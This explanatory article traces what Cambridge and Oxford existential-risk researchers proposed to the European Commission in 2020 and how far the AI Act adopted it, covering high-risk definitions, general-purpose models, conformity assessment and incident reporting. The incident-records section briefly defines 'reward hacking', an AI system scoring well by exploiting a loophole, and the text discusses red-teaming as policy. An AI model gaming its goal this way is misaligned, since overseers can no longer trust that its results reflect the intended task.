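# What existential-risk researchers told the EU about AI regulation in 2020, and how much of it became law

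## The 2020 White Paper and the researchers who answered it

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. It places most duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, meaning those whose use could seriously harm people's safety or rights. The law began as a policy paper, the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, set out options and invited comments. Two groups of academics, one at Cambridge and one at Oxford, replied in June 2020. Both had ties to institutes better known for work on existential risks, which are threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

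Much of what the academics wanted resembles what later became law. Resemblance is weak evidence of influence, especially here, because many of both groups' requests were for the Commission to keep its own plan.

### The law the Commission had in mind

The European Commission wanted binding rules only for AI applications that could do serious harm, to keep the burden light for everyone else, especially small firms. The scheme therefore depended on how "high-risk" was defined. The Commission proposed two "cumulative" criteria, both of which an application had to meet.

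The first criterion was the sector. The law would list every sector where significant risks "can be expected to occur", and the Commission would review the list from time to time. The Commission first suggested healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control, the courts and social security. The second criterion was how people used the application. Within a listed sector, an application would count as high-risk only if that use was likely to create significant risks. Examples were uses with legal effects on a person or company, uses that could injure or kill, and uses whose effects people could not reasonably avoid.

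The Commission gave the example of a hospital's appointment system. Healthcare is a risky sector, so the system meets the first criterion, but it fails the second because a flaw in it would not normally cause harm serious enough to justify legislation. The new requirements would therefore not apply to it, though existing law, such as data protection law, still would. An AI system that chose treatments in the same hospital would presumably meet both criteria.

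Some uses, which the Commission called "exceptional instances", would count as high-risk in any sector. One main example was AI used in recruitment and in decisions affecting workers' rights, so a program that sifted job applicants for the hospital would fall under the rules even though the appointment system would not. The other was AI used for remote biometric identification and other intrusive surveillance. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance in public places by their faces or other bodily features.

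Makers and users of high-risk applications would then face mandatory requirements of several kinds:

- Training data, the examples from which a system learns, would have to be broad enough to cover dangerous situations and representative enough to avoid unlawful discrimination.
- Developers would keep records of how they chose the data and how they built and tested the system, and in some cases would keep the data themselves.
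- Developers would disclose what the system can do, where its limits lie and how accurate it is. Separately, people would learn that they were dealing with a machine, unless that was obvious.
- Systems would have to be accurate, produce reproducible results, cope with errors and resist attacks.
- A human would have to oversee the system, in a form that suited the case. An official might have to approve every refusal of a welfare benefit before it took effect, while for a refused credit card a review afterwards could be enough.

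The Commission also planned specific requirements for remote biometric identification, but it left their content open and promised a public debate on when, if ever, such identification was justified.

Each duty would fall on whoever was best placed to deal with the risk, whether the developer or the organisation using the system. Companies outside the EU would have to comply if they offered their products inside it.

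Before a high-risk application reached the market, it would undergo a conformity assessment, a check that a product meets the legal requirements. The EU already uses such checks for many ordinary products. For AI, the European Commission had in mind testing, inspection or certification, possibly including checks of the algorithms and the training data. Member states could assign the assessments to notified bodies, independent organisations that they designate. A system that failed would have to be fixed, if necessary by retraining it in the EU, and one that kept learning in use might need repeated assessments. National authorities would also monitor systems after they were sold.

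Under the White Paper's plan, AI systems that were not high-risk, such as a hospital's scheduling software, would be exempt from the new requirements. Companies could choose to meet those requirements, or a similar set, in return for a quality label, and their commitments would then be binding. The plan did not cover military AI.

### What the public told the Commission

The Commission first set a deadline of 19 May 2020 but, according to its results page, took comments from 19 February to 14 June. Its *Impact Assessment* (2021), the staff analysis behind the draft law, says more than 1,250 stakeholders commented. Science|Business reported 1,215 responses in *Opinion almost equally divided* (2020), when the Commission published its first overview. The lower count may cover only the online questionnaire.

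Respondents split on the central design choice, whether to confine new rules to high-risk applications. Wahl (2020), in *Commission: Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper*, reported that 42.5% wanted this limit and 30.6% were sceptical of it, while the remaining 27% or so gave another answer or none. Sceptics could have objected because the limit left too much AI unregulated or because they thought any binding rule went too far. Support was higher among industry and business, at 54.6%, according to the Commission's figure quoted in Science|Business.

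According to Science|Business, 42% of respondents wanted a new regulatory framework for AI, 33% thought changes to existing laws could be enough, and 3% considered existing laws sufficient.

The most quoted result is that 90% of respondents rated possible breaches of fundamental rights an important or very important concern. For discriminatory outcomes, the figure was 87%. Respondents chose to answer the Commission's questionnaire on AI, so these percentages describe them rather than Europeans in general.

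Many organisations also sent position papers, which show the plan's weak points more clearly. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 408 of them for the Commission. The most common complaint was about the definition of "high-risk", which at least 74 papers (18%) called unclear or in need of improvement. Some found it too broad, others found it too narrow, and many objected to having only two levels of risk. At least 23% of the papers broadly agreed with the Commission on the mandatory requirements and at least 12% broadly disagreed, while more than half did not mention them. These figures are minimums because the analysts could have missed views expressed only in passing.

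Prior assessment drew some of the sharper opposition. The US Chamber of Commerce warned, in a passage that Renda and colleagues reproduced, that such assessment would become a "significant bottleneck" and that small companies would avoid risky fields or launch their products abroad.

### Who the researchers were

Haydn Belfield, José Hernández-Orallo, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Matthijs Maas, Alexa Hagerty and Jess Whittlestone wrote the Cambridge submission, *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI* (2020). They introduced themselves to the Commission as AI researchers with positions at Cambridge, Copenhagen and the Universitat Politècnica de València, and at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge-based centre that works on AI ethics. They did not mention the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge institute that studies how humanity might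 die out or civilisation collapse, although the centre published the response on its website.

The Oxford submission, *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and no individual signed it. The Centre studies how governments and companies should manage AI. It was then part of the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded at Oxford to study humanity's long-term prospects. The Centre left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent non-profit. The university closed the Institute in April 2024.

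The two groups knew each other's work. Belfield and Shahar Avin, another Cambridge existential-risk researcher, were part of a large team that published a report in April 2020 on how AI developers could back up their safety claims with evidence. The Cambridge submission, which Avin did not co-write, took several of its proposals on testing and record-keeping from that report, and the Centre for the Governance of AI cited the report three times. The Oxford group also cited a paper by Maas on AI accidents. Where the two submissions agree, they should not count as two independent opinions.

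### Support, with additions

Both groups backed the Commission, the Cambridge group more emphatically. Its key recommendation was to keep the proposed framework "and not water it down", and seven of the 28 recommendations in its summary begin with "Keep". It wanted to keep, for example, the clause on exceptional instances and the assessment by outside bodies before sale. Most of the other recommendations begin with "Consider" and propose additions, several of them for later, once the system had been shown to work.

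Belfield and colleagues argued mainly by comparison with engineering. Bridges and power plants must meet strict requirements, they wrote, so it makes little sense to ask less of the self-driving car that crosses the bridge or the AI system that runs the plant. They thought existing EU law could deal with the known problems of AI only to a limited extent. Like the 42.5%, they accepted limiting the new rules to high-risk uses, reasoning that serious harm was most pressing there and that the Commission could extend the rules later.

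They wanted to go faster than the Commission on one point, remote biometric identification in public places, and called for a moratorium on it until the EU had specific rules. This was a minority position. Renda and colleagues counted at least seven position papers in favour of a moratorium and at least 19 in favour of a ban.

The Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford was less enthusiastic. It supported the two criteria, the exceptional instances and independent assessment before sale, but warned that disproportionate or inflexible rules could stifle innovation. It focused more on fixing the definition of risk and on research, since it doubted that anyone yet knew how to test AI systems well enough for the assessments to work. Five of its 16 recommendations concerned international cooperation, which the Cambridge researchers barely discussed. One idea was to convene experts from rival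 countries on the model of the Pugwash Conferences, where American and Soviet participants met informally during the Cold War.

### How little they wrote about long-term risk

Neither submission argues from human extinction. The Cambridge text comes closest, in a long list of worries about AI such as addictive products, exploitative work, disinformation and facial recognition. Near the end, the list includes "advanced systems that are difficult to understand and control", between failures of critical infrastructure and the disruption of economic and social stability, but the text does not develop the point.

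The Oxford group twice used the phrase "potentially catastrophic risks". Its example was AI in nuclear power plants, so it meant rare and very large accidents of a kind regulators already know. Superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, appears only in a footnote, in the title of a paper by Bostrom and two colleagues. The Centre for the Governance of AI cited that paper only to argue that, because AI changes quickly, lawmakers should leave room for later developments rather than try to anticipate them all.

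Neither group explained this restraint in its submission, so any explanation is conjecture. The consultation's format may have contributed. The Cambridge researchers were filling in a questionnaire that asked them to rate six concerns, from safety to accuracy, and extinction was not one of them. But they did go beyond the list by asking the Commission to add security. A better guess may be that extinction did not fit the White Paper's focus on products with identifiable uses, since a hypothetical future system has no sector or intended use to assess. The researchers may also have thought that officials would take them less seriously if they raised extinction, and that outside testing of AI systems was worth having whatever one believed about the distant future. It is just as possible that they wrote about discrimination and unsafe products because they thought those problems mattered.

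### The stages of the law

The requirements for high-risk systems, which were the core of the 2020 plan, still do not apply in December 2026. The main dates are these:

- **2020.** The Commission published the White Paper on 19 February and took comments until 14 June.
- **2021.** On 21 April the Commission proposed the AI Act. In the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) it presented the draft as the next step after the White Paper and described those who had replied as "largely supportive" of regulation.
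- **2024.** The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, adopted the AI Act after adding, among other changes, a chapter on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many different tasks. The Act entered into force on 1 August.
- **2025.** The first bans on particular AI practices took effect on 2 February, and duties for developers of general-purpose models on 2 August. In November the Commission proposed to amend the Act through a "Digital Omnibus on AI".
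- **2026.** The amendments entered into force on 27 July, the first formal changes to the Act according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). New bans, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December.
- **2027 and 2028.** Under the new timetable, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* sets it out, the high-risk requirements will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into products from 2 August 2028.

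## Which AI systems the law should cover: rare disasters, harm to society and general-purpose AI

The Commission planned to place its new duties on AI applications that involved both a risky sector and a risky use. Exceptions such as recruitment and remote biometric identification would be covered even if they didn't meet both criteria. The researchers thought the criteria could miss disasters too rare to count as likely, harm spread thinly across a whole society, and AI with no single sector or use.

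By April 2021 the Commission had dropped the two criteria. Its 2021 proposal treated a system as high-risk if it was a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law already required an outside body to check, as with many medical devices. A system was also high-risk if its purpose appeared on a list with eight headings, including policing, employment and critical infrastructure. The AI Act keeps this design, so some of the researchers' requests were about a test that never became law.

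### Rare disasters

The White Paper classed an application in a listed sector as high-risk if it was used "in such a manner that significant risks are likely to arise". The Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford objected to the word "likely", because catastrophes are usually unlikely. An accident caused by AI in a nuclear power plant may be improbable, but it would do enormous damage, so the group wanted such uses to count as high-risk. It asked the Commission to define risk by both the likelihood and the severity of a harmful event.

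The two tests can give very different results, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a hospital uses AI to suggest drug doses and a nuclear plant uses AI to control its cooling.

| Invented figures | Dosing software | Cooling software |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fatal accident in any one year | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deaths in such an accident | 1 | 5,000 |
| Chance of at least one accident in ten years | 89% | 0.1% |
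| Average deaths per year | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If "likely" means more likely than not within ten years, the dosing software is high-risk and the cooling software is not. If the regulator instead multiplies probability by deaths, the cooling software is two and a half times as dangerous as the dosing software. Multiplication is the simplest way to combine the two numbers, but a regulator who especially feared catastrophes could give large death tolls extra weight.

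The Oxford objection depends on reading the Commission's phrase literally. The phrase can also mean that a use is likely to create a serious danger, as controlling a reactor does even if no accident ever happens. Belfield and colleagues at Cambridge seem to have read it this way, since they thought the criteria already accounted for both severity and likelihood, and they listed nuclear plant operations as a high-risk use. Officials had named energy among the first risky sectors, so they presumably did not mean to exempt reactors. Still, a company's lawyers could have used the ambiguity, and the Oxford wording would have removed it.

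The AI Act defines risk in nearly the words the Oxford group wanted. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, gives risk as the combination of the "probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that ...". The Oxford group was quoting the Commission's own general risk assessment methodology from 2015, and it remarked that other methods usually define risk in the same way. The 2021 proposal did not define risk, although it required the Commission to weigh both severity and probability before adding uses to the list. The definition was in the European Parliament's negotiating text of 2023, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces. The law's drafters could have found the formula without reading the Oxford submission, so the similar wording is little evidence that the submission influenced the Act.

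The definition also has less effect than Oxford had hoped, because the law now classifies most systems by whether their use is on the list. The cooling software would probably count as a safety component in the supply of electricity, and therefore as high-risk, however unlikely a meltdown was. The definition matters more when a maker assesses the risks of a system already on the list, or when the Commission considers adding a new use.

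The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since narrowed the term "safety component". For example, software that only optimises performance no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that reduces a reactor's running costs would therefore be excluded only if its failure could not hurt anyone. The exception for dangerous failures depends on the harm a failure would cause and does not require the failure to be likely, which is close to what the Oxford group wanted.

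### Harm to society and the number of people affected

Early in the White Paper, the European Commission wrote that people should judge AI's impact from the perspective of "society as a whole" as well as the individual's. But its criteria for high-risk uses covered only effects on "the affected parties", meaning particular people and companies.

Both groups of researchers noticed the gap. The Centre for the Governance of AI gave the example of the algorithms that choose what social media users see, which could distort public debate and damage democracy without injuring any identifiable person or violating anyone's rights. Belfield and colleagues worried about disinformation, including faked video and AI-generated text. The Centre suggested counting harm to "public interests", another idea it took from the 2015 methodology, but advised caution because such harm is hard to prove. Many journalists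 had reported that YouTube's algorithm steered people towards ever more radical videos, but the Centre noted that closer inspection had not so far supported the claim.

Both groups also wanted risk assessments to consider the number of users. The Commission proposed to assess the risk of "a given use", but total harm also depends on how many people use a system and how often. The Oxford group thought an application that millions of Europeans used every day deserved more scrutiny than one that hundreds used once a week. The Cambridge group made a similar point by comparing tens of millions of people with thousands. Both said that considering the number of users could also reduce the regulatory burden on small companies.

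The 2021 proposal left most of this out. In August 2021 five of the six researchers who wrote the Cambridge submission, joined by Sam Clarke, sent the Commission further comments, titled *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021). They objected that the Commission could add a use to the high-risk list only if it fell under one of the eight headings and threatened health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already listed.

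The researchers gave the example of a digital assistant that favours certain products or ideologies. It might affect markets and elections even if its effect on any one user was negligible. They asked that the law allow new headings to be added and systems that threatened society at large to be listed. They also wanted makers of high-risk systems to assess harm to society as part of their risk management.

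The legislators kept both conditions. In the introduction to the Act, the European Parliament and Council (2024) acknowledged that AI can harm public interests and that the harm can be "societal", but the introduction imposes no duties. The entry on the high-risk list that comes closest to the researchers' concern covers AI intended to influence elections or how people vote. It overlaps with political advertising on social networks, which the Cambridge group had suggested in 2020 that the Commission consider.

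The Cambridge group also wanted more than two levels of risk. It pointed to a scheme from the German Data Ethics Commission, a government advisory body, and to the EU's rules for medical devices, which become stricter from one class of device to the next. The 2021 proposal and the AI Act both have roughly four levels:

- banned practices
- high-risk systems
- systems with transparency duties only, such as chatbots that must tell people they are machines
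- everything else

This partly meets the request, but the Act does not grade risk as finely as the medical device rules do. Within the high-risk level, a tool that sorts job applications and one that helps control a power grid must meet broadly the same requirements.

The Act's definition of systemic risk, which Parliament and Council added during the negotiations, does include both harm to society and scale. It covers serious effects on the EU market that come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, security or "the society as a whole", among other things. The harm must also be able to spread widely through products built on the model. This closely matches what both groups described in 2020, except that it applies only to dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

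User numbers also matter when the Commission decides whether an individual model carries systemic risk. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider. In the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model counts as having a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission must also consider the number of registered end-users, but the annex sets no threshold for it.

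Recommender systems, the Oxford group's main example, mostly fell outside the AI Act's stricter rules. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms on the high-risk list, but the final law omits them. In *Risk levels*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur counts personalised product suggestions among the uses that face few or no rules.

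Social media feeds instead come under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it creates, including those to elections and public debate, then reduce them and pay for an independent audit every year. With its user threshold and its duty to consider harm to society, this law meets both requests better than the AI Act does.

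The 2026 amendments connect the two laws. The European Parliament and Council made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor under the AI Act for AI built into these very large platforms. They also made the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the starting point for this supervision. They justified the change partly by the platforms' potential to cause "complex and large societal harms".

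### Two predictions about general-purpose AI

The White Paper's criteria relied on each application having a sector and a use. The Centre for the Governance of AI asked what would happen to systems that worked in several sectors, such as cybersecurity tools or personal assistants. It warned that these systems "might evade regulatory scrutiny" even though they posed more risk than systems confined to one sector. In a footnote, the group conceded that such systems were not necessarily common yet, but it named three signs that this was changing, including GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had announced weeks earlier. The group asked the Commission to clarify how the criteria would apply to these systems but did not propose a rule of its own.

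Belfield and colleagues at Cambridge proposed that suppliers of "multi-purpose" AI components meet the same requirements as sellers of finished products. The group expected companies to build more and more products from components bought from someone else. The law could instead make the seller solely responsible and require only that the supplier's terms of sale not hinder compliance. Belfield and colleagues called this "clearly insufficient", because the component itself might be the part that needed testing.

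Several of the Cambridge researchers made the broader argument in public on 14 June 2020, the last day of the consultation, by signing the *Foresight in AI Regulation Open Letter* (2020). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, organised the letter. The signatories included Belfield, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Hernández-Orallo, Hagerty and Shahar Avin, as well as well-known computer scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They urged the Commission to legislate for likely future forms of AI as well as existing ones. They declined to predict how fast AI would progress, but said future systems would be more capable, more flexible and more general.

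Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, replied in July. In ITIF's *EU Policymakers Should Ignore AI Concern Trolls*, he called the odds of AI becoming anywhere near "intelligent" in the foreseeable future "extremely low". He cited the AI scientists Gary Marcus and Pedro Domingos, who argued that existing systems exploited statistical patterns and lacked common sense. He also thought lawmakers could wait. Governments had left the internet largely unregulated for two decades, he wrote, and nobody in 1995 could have drafted sensible rules for social media.

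The signatories were right about the direction of AI, though their forecast was vague enough that it was unlikely to be wrong. Atkinson's forecast was bolder and soon proved wrong. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, in November 2022. By December 2026, general-purpose models could finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A law on AI has to deal with what such systems can do, even if people still dispute whether they understand anything.

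Atkinson's advice to wait has proved better than his forecast, because the EU managed to write rules for general-purpose AI after the technology arrived. But it could do so quickly because a bill was already under negotiation.

### From no rules to separate rules

The 2021 proposal contained no specific duties for makers of general-purpose AI. It tied the high-risk rules to a system's intended purpose, but general-purpose models have no single intended purpose. Clarke and colleagues raised this problem in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. They wrote that if a company adapted a general language model such as GPT-3 for decisions in law or healthcare, it was unclear whether that company or the model's maker would have to meet the requirements, and that this uncertainty could create loopholes. They urged the Commission to settle the matter before such models dominated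 the market.

The legislators took more than two years to decide how to regulate general-purpose AI, and changed their approach several times. In late 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's meetings, drafted an article on it. Under the draft, the maker of a general-purpose system would not be covered by the law just for offering it, but a company that gave the system a high-risk purpose would take on the law's duties.

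The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) argued that the law should bind the original developers. Hundreds of products can depend on one model, so one flaw can affect them all, and a small company that builds on the model may be unable to find or fix it. The Institute wanted an outside body to check these systems before release, similar to the Cambridge group's 2020 request.

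The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online. It wanted the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had adapted them, to apply to general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses. A developer could avoid this by ruling out all such uses in its instructions. This was probably the closest version in the negotiations to the Cambridge request.

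In June 2023, Parliament instead proposed separate duties for the makers of "foundation models", its term for models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. The duties would apply regardless of how others used the models. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the AI Act follows Parliament in setting separate duties for model makers.

Makers of general-purpose models must document how they built and tested them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Makers of free and open-source models can be exempt from some of these duties. Makers of models with systemic risk, open-source or not, must also notify the Commission, test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

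A model belongs to this stricter group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). The European Commission has estimated that such training costs tens of millions of euros. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the group, and it can change the threshold as technology advances.

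OpenAI trained GPT-3 with roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold, so the model that both groups used as a warning would not be presumed to carry systemic risk. It would probably still count as a general-purpose model, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10²³ operations as a rough guide for models that generate language. The Cambridge submission asked for records of the computing power behind AI systems to help auditors notice work that a company had not reported. It did not suggest using computing power to decide whom the law should cover.

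### How the law differs from the 2020 request

Suppose a small company adapts a general-purpose language model to screen job applicants. Under the Cambridge proposal, both the company and the model's maker would have had to meet the same requirements, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight. Under the AI Act, only the company must meet those requirements, because it is the provider of a high-risk system. The model's maker has separate duties for general-purpose models.

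Article 25 of the Act, which the 2026 amendments strengthened, fills part of the gap by making suppliers help. The supplier of a model and the company that builds it into a high-risk system must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the company needs to comply, and breaches can now lead to fines. A firm that turns someone else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one can also demand documentation, a list of known failures and access for testing, unless the original maker had clearly ruled out such a change. Suppliers must therefore do much more than offer the harmless terms of sale that the Cambridge group had dismissed, but they still do not have to meet the high-risk requirements.

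The law also imposes duties on systemic risk, and neither group proposed anything like them in 2020. These duties depend on what a model can do, so they apply even if nobody ever uses it in hiring or healthcare. They also cover dangers to public security and society that the high-risk list mostly leaves out. The Cambridge proposal would instead have extended the rules for high-risk products up the supply chain, so a supplier's duties would have depended on someone using its component for a high-risk purpose.

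### What applies in December 2026

The duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Makers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

For the first year the Commission could not penalise anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It alone supervises the models. Under the 2026 amendments its AI Office also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as chatbots. Exceptions include systems in medical devices and critical infrastructure.

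Legislators postponed the part of the Act that includes Article 25. In the hiring example, the language model's maker already has duties that the Commission can enforce, but the high-risk requirements do not apply to the company that screens job applicants with the model until 2 December 2027.

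## How AI systems should be tested and monitored: outside assessors, red-teaming and incident reports

The Cambridge researchers cared more about checking that companies meet legal requirements than about anything else in the White Paper. They wanted an independent testing centre to examine every high-risk system before use. Under the AI Act, the makers of most systems on the high-risk list will instead assess their own work.

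### Outside assessors or the makers themselves

In 2020 the Commission suggested that independent notified bodies could check high-risk systems before sale. Belfield and colleagues urged it to keep this plan and gave three reasons not to rely on self-assessment:

- Small firms would be at a disadvantage if each had to build its own system of assessment.
- Developers often lack expertise in the risks their products create, so it would be better to build up that expertise in dedicated centres.
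- Self-assessment had already failed at Volkswagen, Boeing, Google and Amazon, and such companies should not be "marking their own homework".

The group did not explain its examples. Boeing fits the argument well, because the US aviation regulator let the company's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Volkswagen fits less well, because it cheated official emissions tests by programming diesel cars to recognise them and run more cleanly while being tested. University researchers helped expose the fraud by measuring exhaust on the road.

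The Cambridge group wanted the centres to advise companies before, during and after the assessment, as well as pass or fail them. That would help small firms, but a centre that advised on a design would then have to judge its own advice. The AI Act bars notified bodies from consultancy that could compromise their independence.

The Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford agreed that self-assessment would not be "sufficient or fair", because some high-risk uses could be catastrophic and because small companies would bear the burden. It added in a footnote that self-assessment might suit some levels of risk if the law distinguished more of them. In the public consultation, where respondents could choose more than one answer, the most popular was a combination of checks before and after sale, at 62%. Outside assessment of high-risk applications before sale had 28% support, and self-assessment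 had 21%.

Article 43 of the AI Act divides the work as follows:

| High-risk system | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition | An outside body, or the maker if it has fully applied official technical standards |
| Systems under the other seven headings of the high-risk list, such as recruitment, policing and critical infrastructure | The maker |
| AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often an outside body |

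A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants can assess the program itself, and nobody outside the company has to examine it before employers use it. The company must check that its quality management meets the law, use its technical documents to check whether the program satisfies each requirement, and confirm that it built the program as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark (the EU's sign that a product meets its rules) and enters the program in an EU database.

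A maker can decide that a system on the list is not high-risk if it thinks the system poses no significant risk. A program that only does a narrow clerical task might qualify, but one that profiles people never does. Belfield and colleagues had warned that leaving this judgement to developers would create legal uncertainty. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council simplified the registration of these systems, but makers must still document their reasoning before sale and show it to the authorities on request.

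The Commission said in 2021 that it had chosen self-assessment because AI was changing quickly, regulation was at an early stage, and few people yet knew how to audit such systems. It thought makers' own checks could be a reasonable start, provided national authorities enforced the rules firmly afterwards. The authorities would be able to inspect source code and data, order products off the market and impose fines. Many products containing AI already went to outside assessors under other laws, and the Commission did not want to disrupt that arrangement.

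The Commission and the researchers both based their arguments partly on a shortage of expertise. The Cambridge group thought developers lacked expertise and wanted to build it up in testing centres, while the Commission thought auditors lacked it and wanted to wait. The Oxford group's own evidence supports the Commission's position. The group quoted a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found testing methods "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI was safe. It also asked the EU to fund research on these methods.

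A shortage of auditors is a good reason to phase in outside assessment, but a weaker one for going without it indefinitely, because auditors learn by auditing and the Act requires little of it. As of July 2026, biometrics was still the only heading under which outside assessment could be required. The Commission can extend it to the other seven without a new law, though it must consider whether enough auditors are available.

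The Commission's plan also depended on strong national authorities. In 2026 Parliament and the Council cited delays in setting up those authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The AI Act also does little to address Oxford's main concern. Software that helps run a power station falls under critical infrastructure, so its maker checks its compliance with the Act, although nuclear regulators have their own rules.

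By August 2021 the Cambridge group's key recommendation had largely disappeared from the draft law. Clarke and colleagues did not ask for it to be restored in the feedback they sent that month. They concentrated on the technical specifications that makers would use to check their own systems, and warned that industry could capture them. In their example, a company knows that its digital health adviser is less accurate for one group of patients, so it lobbies for a measure of fairness that hides the problem. They wanted civil society groups to attend the meetings and submit proposals.

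### Red-teaming

Red-teaming means having people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. The Cambridge group took the idea from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), the April 2020 report by Miles Brundage of OpenAI, Shahar Avin and dozens of colleagues. They were concerned that AI companies had published ethical principles without giving outsiders any way to check whether the companies followed them. They recommended ten remedies, including these:

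- Developers should red-team their systems and share their methods.
- Developers should try paying outsiders who find biased or unsafe behaviour, as software companies already pay people who find security flaws.
- Developers should share more information about AI incidents.
- A task force should study how to carry out and fund audits by third parties.

The April 2020 report mostly recommended voluntary action, and on audits it proposed nothing beyond the task force. The Cambridge submission two months later went much further on audits, recommending compulsory assessment. It discussed red-teaming only briefly. The European Commission had called for "mitigating measures" against attacks on AI systems without naming any, and Belfield and colleagues suggested red-teaming as one example, alongside bounties and more secure chips.

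Clarke and colleagues tried again in August 2021. They proposed adding a sentence to the draft's Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, saying that measures in these areas "may also include red-teaming" and several other techniques. The final article leaves out even this optional wording and does not mention red-teaming, although it names more types of attack than the draft did.

Makers of high-risk systems have no explicit duty to red-team. They must test a system before sale against measures they have set in advance, consider how people might foreseeably misuse it, and make it resilient to attack. Showing resilience would be hard without attacking the system at some point, but the law lets makers choose the method.

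Both groups also wanted AI systems to be tested together, because systems that are safe alone can be dangerous in combination. The Oxford group's example was the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market. The Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems, but it does not require makers to test systems together.

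The duty is much firmer for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models. Article 55 requires their makers to carry out and document "adversarial testing", and Annex XI, which lists the documents they must keep, gives red-teaming as an example. Cambridge's 2021 sentence would only have suggested red-teaming to makers of high-risk systems, as a defence against attacks. The Act's requirement covers a different group of companies and is meant to find and reduce large-scale risks of any origin. Leading developers were already red-teaming their models by 2023, when legislators worked on these rules, so the legislators could have taken the idea from many places.

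Article 55 does not require outsiders to do the testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to compliance that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, while Meta refused.

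This is the closest the EU has come to Cambridge's testing centres for the most capable models, but the company chooses the evaluator, and the evaluator cannot block a release. The Code also has less legal force than official standards. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research guide last updated in October 2026, explains that only those standards create a legal presumption that a company complies, and that the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

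### Incident records

Belfield and colleagues wanted companies to record notable bugs, unexpected behaviour and "reward hacking", in which a system scores well on its assigned goal by exploiting a loophole. The records would cover both development and use, and could go into a shared, anonymous database for everyone to learn from. They also asked for audit trails, which are step-by-step logs like those kept by an aircraft's flight recorder.

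The Oxford group also wanted an incident database, in the EU and internationally. It expected companies to hesitate to report incidents that might damage their reputations, so it suggested making reports anonymous, requiring them by law or paying for them. Its model was the European Medicines Agency's central store of drug safety reports. In 2021 Clarke and colleagues noted that the draft law already required makers to report serious incidents, and said the EU could "easily" turn those reports into an anonymised database.

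The Act contains most of the parts of such a system but does not combine them. Article 73 requires the maker of a high-risk system to tell national authorities about a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within ten days if someone has died, and within two if it has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The authorities must then notify the Commission. Article 55 requires makers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days. High-risk systems must also log events automatically, which meets part of the request for audit trails.

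None of these reports has to go into a database that other companies can consult. The EU database created by Article 71 is a register of high-risk systems. It can show that a maker has recalled a product, but it is not designed to collect accounts of what went wrong. Regulators should gain the overview that the Oxford group wanted for them, but developers will learn about one another's failures only if someone chooses to make them public.

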